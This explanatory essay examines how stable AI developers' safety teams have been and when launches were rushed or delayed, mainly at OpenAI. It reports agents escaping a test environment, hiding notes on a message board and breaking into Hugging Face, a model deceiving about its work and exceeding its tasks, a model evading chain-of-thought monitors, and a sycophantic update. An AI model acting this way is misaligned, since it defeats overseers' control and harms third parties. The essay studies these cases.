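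There is a good case for automating some of this work. Human reviewers who approve every change to a button have less time for dangerous products. If Meta automated 90 per cent of its reviews and kept all its reviewers, they could spend ten times as long on each remaining case. Instant answers would also let a product team learn about a requirement at the design stage instead of a week before launch. The AI system would not relax the requirements for a team that was in a hurry or had friends in the review office.

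The reviewers' job would change from judging products to handling exceptions and, presumably, maintaining the rules. Much would depend on whether the system recognised the exceptions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new features are seriously risky and the system passes 45 of them to human reviewers. The other five would launch without independent human review. Overworked reviewers might miss more than five, so automation could still be an improvement, but only if the product team fills in the questionnaires accurately. That team wants to launch, and it may leave out a problem to avoid a delay or because it hasn't noticed it.

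An AI system could ask follow-up questions about odd answers, as human reviewers can, but it would miss the information reviewers pick up that no form asks for, such as a strange test result mentioned over lunch. The plan would also leave the product team to confirm its own compliance, which is a greater loss of independence than automating the first assessment. Meta could reduce this risk by having human reviewers examine a random sample of the automated approvals, including features the system had rated as safe, and publishing how many serious problems they found.

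## How stable have safety teams at AI developers been?

Safety staff find it easier to persuade people if they and the managers above them stay in their posts. It is not simple to say who held which post at OpenAI, because the company has had several safety teams at once and reporters often treat the leader of any of them as its head of safety. In July 2026 the technology site Gizmodo joked that "a head of safety at OpenAI is pretty much always leaving", but the five people it listed had done five different jobs.

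| Team | Main task | Leader | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling future AI more intelligent than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for highly capable AI | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 |
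| | | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 |
| | | Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Tests and safeguards for current models | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 |
| | | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 |
| | | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head | From July 2026 |

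Only Preparedness and Safety Systems were much involved in checking models before launch. The other three teams did research or gave advice, so closing them did not remove a check that models had to pass before launch, although the remaining staff may have drawn conclusions about the company's priorities.

### Two teams close in 2024

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time. One of the team's two leaders, Sutskever, was already senior in the company as its chief scientist. Even so, about six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never got the promised computing power.

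Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI merged the team into its wider research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

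Sutskever left on friendlier terms, at least in public, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would safely build AGI (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work). But he had voted to fire Altman the previous November and then changed his mind, so his position would have been awkward whatever the company did about safety. The missing computing power is better evidence that the team was a low priority than either man's farewell, even though anonymous sources reported it.

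Miles Brundage's departure in October 2024 looks less like a protest. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He thought neither was, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. *End of an Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, quotes his reasons for leaving after six years. He wanted more independence, and the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he thought some limits were reasonable. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company.

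Brundage also wrote that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. Obsolete quotes a commenter who inferred from this that the executives and the board weren't listening, which is possible, but an adviser whose advice was heard could say the same. OpenAI then split up his team, moving the economists under a new chief economist and other staff and projects elsewhere in the company.

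Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also announced her departure in September 2024. She had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff, according to Fortune (2024). Lilian Weng, who had led Safety Systems, left that November.

### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team was supposed to find out whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and design ways to prevent one. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

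His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down after about eight months and became an "intern" on a healthcare team. He cheerfully described the change as a return to hands-on work after years in management. OpenAI said it had divided preparedness work among several teams and put all governance under its internal Safety Advisory Group.

The post of head of Preparedness then seems to have been empty for about ten months, until Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic, a rival developer, in February 2026. By mid-August he had left the post to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The three heads held the post for about seven months on average, roughly as long as plant managers at BP's Texas City refinery held theirs between 2001 and 2003.

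Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the Safety Advisory Group from early 2025. Under the new rules, the chair would serve for one year, which the company said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". A fixed term lets the company plan a handover, which it can't do when someone leaves suddenly. But a chair who will soon need another job at the company has some reason to avoid upsetting people, as an interim head does.

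Turnover was also high on the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 to advise its board. Besides directors, the committee included five senior employees. By April 2025 only two of them, the chief scientist and the head of security, still had the same or similar jobs. Mądry had moved to a different role at OpenAI, and Weng and the co-founder John Schulman had left the company.

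OpenAI's written safety rules were more stable than the people in charge of them. In April 2025 it published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which Candela had helped to prepare and which gave more detail about who makes decisions. But staff did not necessarily know the rules. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". The complaint is more about secrecy between teams than about turnover, though that secrecy would have made the job harder for a new head to learn.

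### Mission Alignment

Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team on the day Murati announced that she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up" and became "chief futurist". He left OpenAI that July after nine years.

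OpenAI closed two teams with different jobs, Superalignment and Mission Alignment, though several reports describe the second as the successor to the first. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone, and it took over some projects from AGI Readiness when Brundage left. Its closure is better evidence of the company's interest in broad questions of policy and purpose than of its research on controlling AI.

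### The reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over Safety Systems in 2024. He lasted the longest of the recent leaders, but in July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving. OpenAI had just merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

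Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a staff memo that Zeff saw and described in WIRED. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly", and that this had created bigger problems coordinating safety work than ever before. In a separate statement, he said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

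The memo is useful evidence about schedule pressure because an executive wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If releases come faster and safety teams don't grow to match, their staff will have less time for each release. Chen's answer was to involve them sooner, which had also worked better for the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

Critics were more worried about the reporting line. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes their argument that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the aidatumpoint newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The arrangement resembles the one at NASA's Marshall center in 1986, where the head of quality reported to the director in charge of hardware development.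 One difference is that Glaese had led alignment, which is safety research, so the safety staff's new boss knew something about their work.

It is unclear how much independence they lost, because OpenAI has said little about whom Heidecke reported to before. The parts of the memo that Zeff quotes don't include a reason for his departure. Gizmodo pointed out that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had pushed safety procedures aside to release products faster, and suggested that a young industry might still be working out where safety checks belong.

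### Was Preparedness disbanded?

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in other teams. The company was reportedly streamlining before going public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. In a statement quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), it said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own story and said that Scandinaro's move was the only change.

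The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest. In both, different people are in charge of different hazards, and in April 2025 OpenAI had already described preparedness work as spread over several teams. Constantin objected in the original article that "no single team now holds the whole picture". According to OpenAI, Jain has that overview, but he also has to run the rest of Safety Systems. A specialist in biological risk who wants to delay a model now has at least three managers above them: Jain, Glaese and Chen.

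OpenAI's statement left "interim" out of Jain's title. Jain may have got the job permanently by then, or a spokesperson may have shortened the title.

### Strategy and the summer's other departures

Executives outside safety also left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser had all left or announced their departure within about a month. Axios attributed the changes more to strategy than to the AI industry's usual competition for talent. Brockman wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in selling to businesses, and one unnamed source described a long-overdue clearing out of poorly performing leaders.

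The explanation fits some of these executives better than others, since Simo left for health reasons, and it is harder to apply to the safety leaders. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, and Agarwal, the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group, left in July. Axios's account doesn't show that either departure was part of a plan to sell more to businesses. Still, Dresser had also been in her job for less than a year, so short tenures that summer were not limited to safety staff.

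David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned around the start of October and criticised the company's culture in an essay (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Some coverage again overstated the seniority of the person leaving. *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026) calls Robinson the head of the safety team in its headline, but the article explains that he ran a smaller group, safety transparency, within Safety Systems. He had also been the main author of the second Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI lost someone who knew the reasons for the framework's rules.

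### The October dismissals

OpenAI confirmed in the same week that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with their views. Its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

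Part of the dispute goes back to July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact. He later wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.

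Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. He wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

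OpenAI rejected this account. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and would still bring in outside evaluators.

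OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI said publicly that the researchers had "violated clear policies" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the rules and a list of what each person shared would settle much of this dispute, but OpenAI has published neither. It may have ordinary legal reasons for not discussing former employees.

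Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, the dismissals could reduce the influence of the safety staff who remain. Staff who aren't sure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less, and outside evaluators depend on such conversations to know where to look. The dismissed researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They aren't neutral, and such fear is hard to measure from outside, but it is reasonable to expect it when a company dismisses people without explaining exactly why.

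OpenAI had given a similar reason in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, so that case was also connected to the fight over Altman's job. Five such dismissals in about two and a half years might suggest that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than other staff, but they might also reflect that safety staff talk to outsiders more than most engineers do.

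OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted that she had opposed a planned "adult" mode for ChatGPT. The timing alone can't show whether she was fired for the alleged discrimination or for her opposition.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has had well-publicised resignations too. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left in February 2026 with a two-page letter saying he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". He was worried about several crises, not only AI, and planned to study poetry. In the passages Tech Brew quotes, he does not accuse Anthropic of overruling him on a particular product.

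Another Anthropic researcher resigned later in the year and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR reported that the attack on Hugging Face had contributed to the decision. That attack involved a failure at OpenAI, not Anthropic, which suggests that resignations are not always a response to the employer's own conduct.

These two departures show little about how long Anthropic's safety leaders usually stay or how much its reporting lines have changed. The same is true of the other three companies, where the public record is even thinner. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which a company creates an idealistic team, loses interest and cuts its funding. When employees complain publicly, the company disbands the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Its examples are Frances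 Haugen, who became a whistleblower at Meta, and Google's AI ethics team after Timnit Gebru's departure.

The cycle is plausible, and OpenAI's disbanded teams fit parts of it. But the Meta and Google examples are several years old and involve social media and AI ethics, so they can't establish how stable the teams that now test Google DeepMind's and Meta's most capable models have been.

Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left in one week in February 2026, by which point half of the founding members had gone. Tech Brew included them in a story about people responsible for keeping AI safe, but neither co-founder mentioned a safety dispute in their farewell, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Their exits are better evidence of turnover among senior staff in general than of instability in safety teams.

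### Where the leavers went

Some of the people who left OpenAI continued their safety work at a competitor. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024, and several of Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. Others joined OpenAI. Scandinaro came from Anthropic, as Korbak had earlier. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour by AI models.

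Safety researchers who move to another company can take their methods for testing models with them, so the field doesn't necessarily lose anything. It may even benefit if the new employer listens to them more. But the company they left will keep releasing models without their help.

Other moves are harder to classify. Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligence, and Brundage went into independent policy research, so neither abandoned the subject. Weng co-founded Thinking Machines, a general AI developer, and Schulman moved there after about six months at Anthropic. Sharma, who turned to poetry, is a clearer loss to the field, at least for now.

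### Do safety staff leave more often than other staff?

A list of departures can't show that safety staff fare worse than their colleagues, because reporters seldom write about the resignations of other staff, such as database engineers. OpenAI also made departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, a practice that became public only in May 2024. Staff who left before then had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so the number of angry resignations since may partly reflect how free people felt to speak.

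Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI's governance research in April 2024, gave the most widely repeated figures. That August, he told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

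Kokotajlo's estimate implies a loss of 47 per cent of the AGI safety staff within months. The claim grew as other people repeated it. A later Fortune article changed "nearly half" of the AGI safety staff to "around half" of all safety-focused staff, and Obsolete changed it to "more than half" of the AGI group. The original number was a rough count by a critic who had already left, and it excluded people who worked on the safety of current products.

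Judging whether 14 departures out of 30 is unusual requires the departure rate for other employees over the same months. If 20 per cent of them had left, chance alone would produce a loss this large among 30 people only about once in 1,000 times, compared with about once in eight if 35 per cent had left. Departures also cluster, because people follow their friends and managers out, so even the 20 per cent comparison would be less decisive than these odds suggest.

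In another rough count, Obsolete found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company in October 2024. That works out at about 30 per cent leaving each year. But the group included builders as well as safety staff, and some authors may have been counted twice. Obsolete also warned that the count doesn't mean much, since five years is a very long time at a start-up.

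Growth may have changed OpenAI as much as departures did. It had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, so more than half were new even if nobody had left. Most colleagues of a safety engineer who stayed throughout would never have seen an earlier warning turn out to be right. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

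Ordinary retention rates would also miss some of the changes that matter most to a safety office. Mądry and Candela both stayed at OpenAI when they stopped leading Preparedness, so the company would have counted them as retained. A more useful figure would be the share of safety staff still in the same post a year later, compared with the share of engineers and product managers at the same company. Collecting that figure from several developers would show whether OpenAI loses safety staff unusually fast or mainly gets more attention when it does.

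## Have AI developers launched over safety concerns, or held back because of them?

AI developers have launched models while some testers still had doubts, and they have also delayed or cancelled launches over safety concerns. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. Its staff have talked to reporters unusually often, and the company has published accounts of some of its own mistakes, so it may look worse than rivals that have said less.

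Outsiders usually hear about rushed launches from unhappy employees and about delays from company announcements, so accounts of rushed launches lean towards the staff's view and accounts of delays towards the executives'.

### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cites sources who said that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. The *Washington Post* had earlier reported that staff squeezed the tests into one week. The sources may have started counting at different points, but both periods are much shorter than the roughly six months testers had for GPT-4.

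The *Post*'s sources said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Like the lorries that the chief executive of the invented battery company booked too early, a party makes it harder for a safety engineer to ask for another week, because a delay after the invitations are out would embarrass the company.

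The first results suggested that GPT-4o was safe enough, so managers had no clear warning when they launched it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, those results rested on incomplete data, and a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI's August system card placed GPT-4o just above the threshold for "medium" persuasion risk. The company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models, so a longer test would probably have led to the same decision. But nobody could have known that in May, and a test that short could also have missed a more serious risk.

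In 2022, some releases seem to have skipped safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that had to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without that approval. Hagey also reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Helen Toner, a director at the time, found this out by asking for proof.

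### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the decision to launch in more detail than AI developers usually give.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by talking to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers had no score to support their unease. The company trusted the users' response and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

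The trial was almost bound to mislead OpenAI. People tend to enjoy praise, so the fault that bothered the testers probably raised the score that led OpenAI to overrule them. A longer trial with more users might only have made the company more confident. OpenAI also thought it had made the problem worse by training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers.

OpenAI's testers voiced their concerns, unlike the NASA engineers who fell silent for lack of data, but managers gave more weight to the numbers. No one has reported that a deadline forced the decision. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, so their warning was vaguer than it looks in hindsight, and a company would release very few updates if it cancelled every one that felt slightly off to someone.

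Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good. It also acknowledged that flattery could harm people, for instance by encouraging risky behaviour or making them too dependent on the chatbot.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In the same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months previously. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

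Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can ask a model more questions in an afternoon than a person could in a month, so shorter testing is not necessarily worse. But automated tests are less effective at finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The capabilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 were presumably of this kind, and more computing power might not have revealed them sooner.

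Developers have also published some safety reports long after the launch.

| Model or product | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About 12 weeks later |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |
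| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | Same day |

Google described the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). That distinction is reasonable if the model can't do anything dangerous that older models couldn't, but the company itself decides which models count as frontier.

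A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since staff may have finished them and then taken weeks to write them up. But it means outsiders can't spot gaps in the tests before people start using the model. Even a report published on time may need correction. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain, among other things, that finding no failures in its tests did not prove that the model was reliable in all settings.

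### The break-in at Hugging Face

Safety reviews before a launch would not have prevented the most serious incident of 2026, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still inside OpenAI's test environment. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left one another notes on a message board that staff didn't know existed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that watching agents' records closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

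OpenAI did have a monitoring system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had concentrated on the work they considered riskiest, including the largest training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. But METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reports that when two researchers from METR and Redwood Research began examining the system, it did not cover any reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's August statement had listed reinforcement learning runs among its priorities.

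The gap is easier to establish than the reason for it. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company may have left some tests unmonitored to save money or time, or because staff believed the tests were harmless. There is no public evidence that someone turned off a monitor to meet a launch date. Haste is a plausible explanation, as it is for Uber's missing safety office, but it is not the only one.

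Under OpenAI's new procedure, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it raises its most serious alarm. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. As written, the procedure means a worried employee no longer has to prove that something is wrong before work stops.

### The slowed release of Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing how well an unreleased model called Astra could carry out cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of ability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day and paused any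 work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's written rules were an important cause of this decision. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also put the burden of proof on the builders, slowing down because its staff could not show that Astra was below the threshold.

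But the rule worked only because someone ran the tests and reported an unwelcome result. In its statements, OpenAI describes what "we" concluded but doesn't say who made the final decision or whether any executives resisted it. The safety staff supplied the evidence, but it is unknown how hard they had to argue.

Some of the slowdown would have happened without the rule. After the break-in, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In the week of the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later said that the break-in and Astra had made its safety work more urgent. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. The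 company may have planned some of these measures before July, but an attack by its own agents must have made them easier to approve.

Politicians were also applying pressure. In July, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. TechSpot (2026) wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. The Sanders post it displayed is dated 10 August, three days after OpenAI slowed Astra, so it can't explain the first announcement.

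Pressure from employees may have mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, as saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, safety staff can influence a decision without taking part in it, because executives fear the staff will resign. This influence is unreliable, since it works only while the staff are hard to replace and the company minds losing them.

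On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI had not published a release date before then, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay.

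OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new model refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also built a simulated test based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

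OpenAI still released Astra with a monitoring problem unsolved. AI developers monitor models partly by reading their "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Only two weeks earlier, OpenAI had listed monitoring as one of its three main safeguards. The company judged that Astra's better behaviour outweighed the weakness. That may be right, but good behaviour is harder to confirm when a model is harder to monitor.

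### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it used other companies' tools and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission.

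Of the launches discussed here, this is the best evidence that safety work changed a decision. The company had a date in mind but cancelled the launch after its researchers found a fault. How long they had for the tests and who made the final decision are not public. The cancellation came less than four weeks after the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, so they had little time for testing between the two.

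A written threshold seems to have mattered less here than it did in August. Jain, the head of Safety Systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned task and having it keep trying when it "hits friction," according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. No published rule specifies how much deception or overstepping is too much, so somebody had to judge. A more impatient company could have accepted slightly more of either and released the model on schedule.

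OpenAI had several reasons not to release the model. It had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend if it had then caused another incident. The fault was also already visible, so managers only had to believe an existing result, rather than approve a search that might find nothing.

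Cancelling was also a fairly small setback for OpenAI. The company had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that month, so its customers already had something new. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for deception, although OpenAI may have run similar tests before.

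### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not. That August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic published a report and maintained that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards.

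The company had been more cautious about releases than about training. It first offered its powerful Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations, and released a safer version in June. This fits its argument, because restricting access reduces misuse and gives competitors less time to catch up than pausing training would.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

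From the announcement, the delay appears to have been an executive's choice rather than the result of a written rule. Amodei had been publicly calling for the industry to slow down since September, and would have looked inconsistent if Anthropic had carried on at full speed. Safety staff may well have asked for the time, but we can't tell from the announcement whether he would have granted it without his public campaign. A delay that depends on one executive's judgement can also end when that person changes their mind or leaves.

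The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Six weeks of work could still help protect the next model from theft or find faults before training begins, even if the delay barely changes when powerful AI arrives.

### When waiting is easier

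OpenAI had delayed models before 2026. It held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because of possible misuse and spent seven months on alignment testing before releasing GPT-4, according to mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. In those years it had fewer rivals and far fewer customers waiting for its next model.

The delay in July 2025 is harder to explain by a lack of competition. OpenAI was about to release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, when Altman announced that staff needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) noted that this was the model's second delay. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that Altman was cautious because the company could not take the model back after releasing it. OpenAI released it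 about three and a half weeks later, after staff had trained a version to be dangerous and checked how much harm it could do.

This decision came less than three months after OpenAI launched the flattering update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. The company could withdraw a bad version of ChatGPT within days but could not withdraw an open-weight model, so it made sense to demand more evidence before releasing the open-weight model. The same executives may therefore seem more careful about one launch than another even if they listen to safety staff just as much.

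In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI's staff could also point to a recent disaster, the break-in at Hugging Face. Ethics staff at other software companies have found it easier to win changes during a crisis, and OpenAI slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 within about ten weeks of disclosing the break-in. If the crisis explains most of OpenAI's caution, that caution will fade as people forget the incident. If the new rules and monitoring explain it, OpenAI will probably keep delaying unsafe models after several quiet months. The two decisions were too close together to show which explanation is right.

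### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

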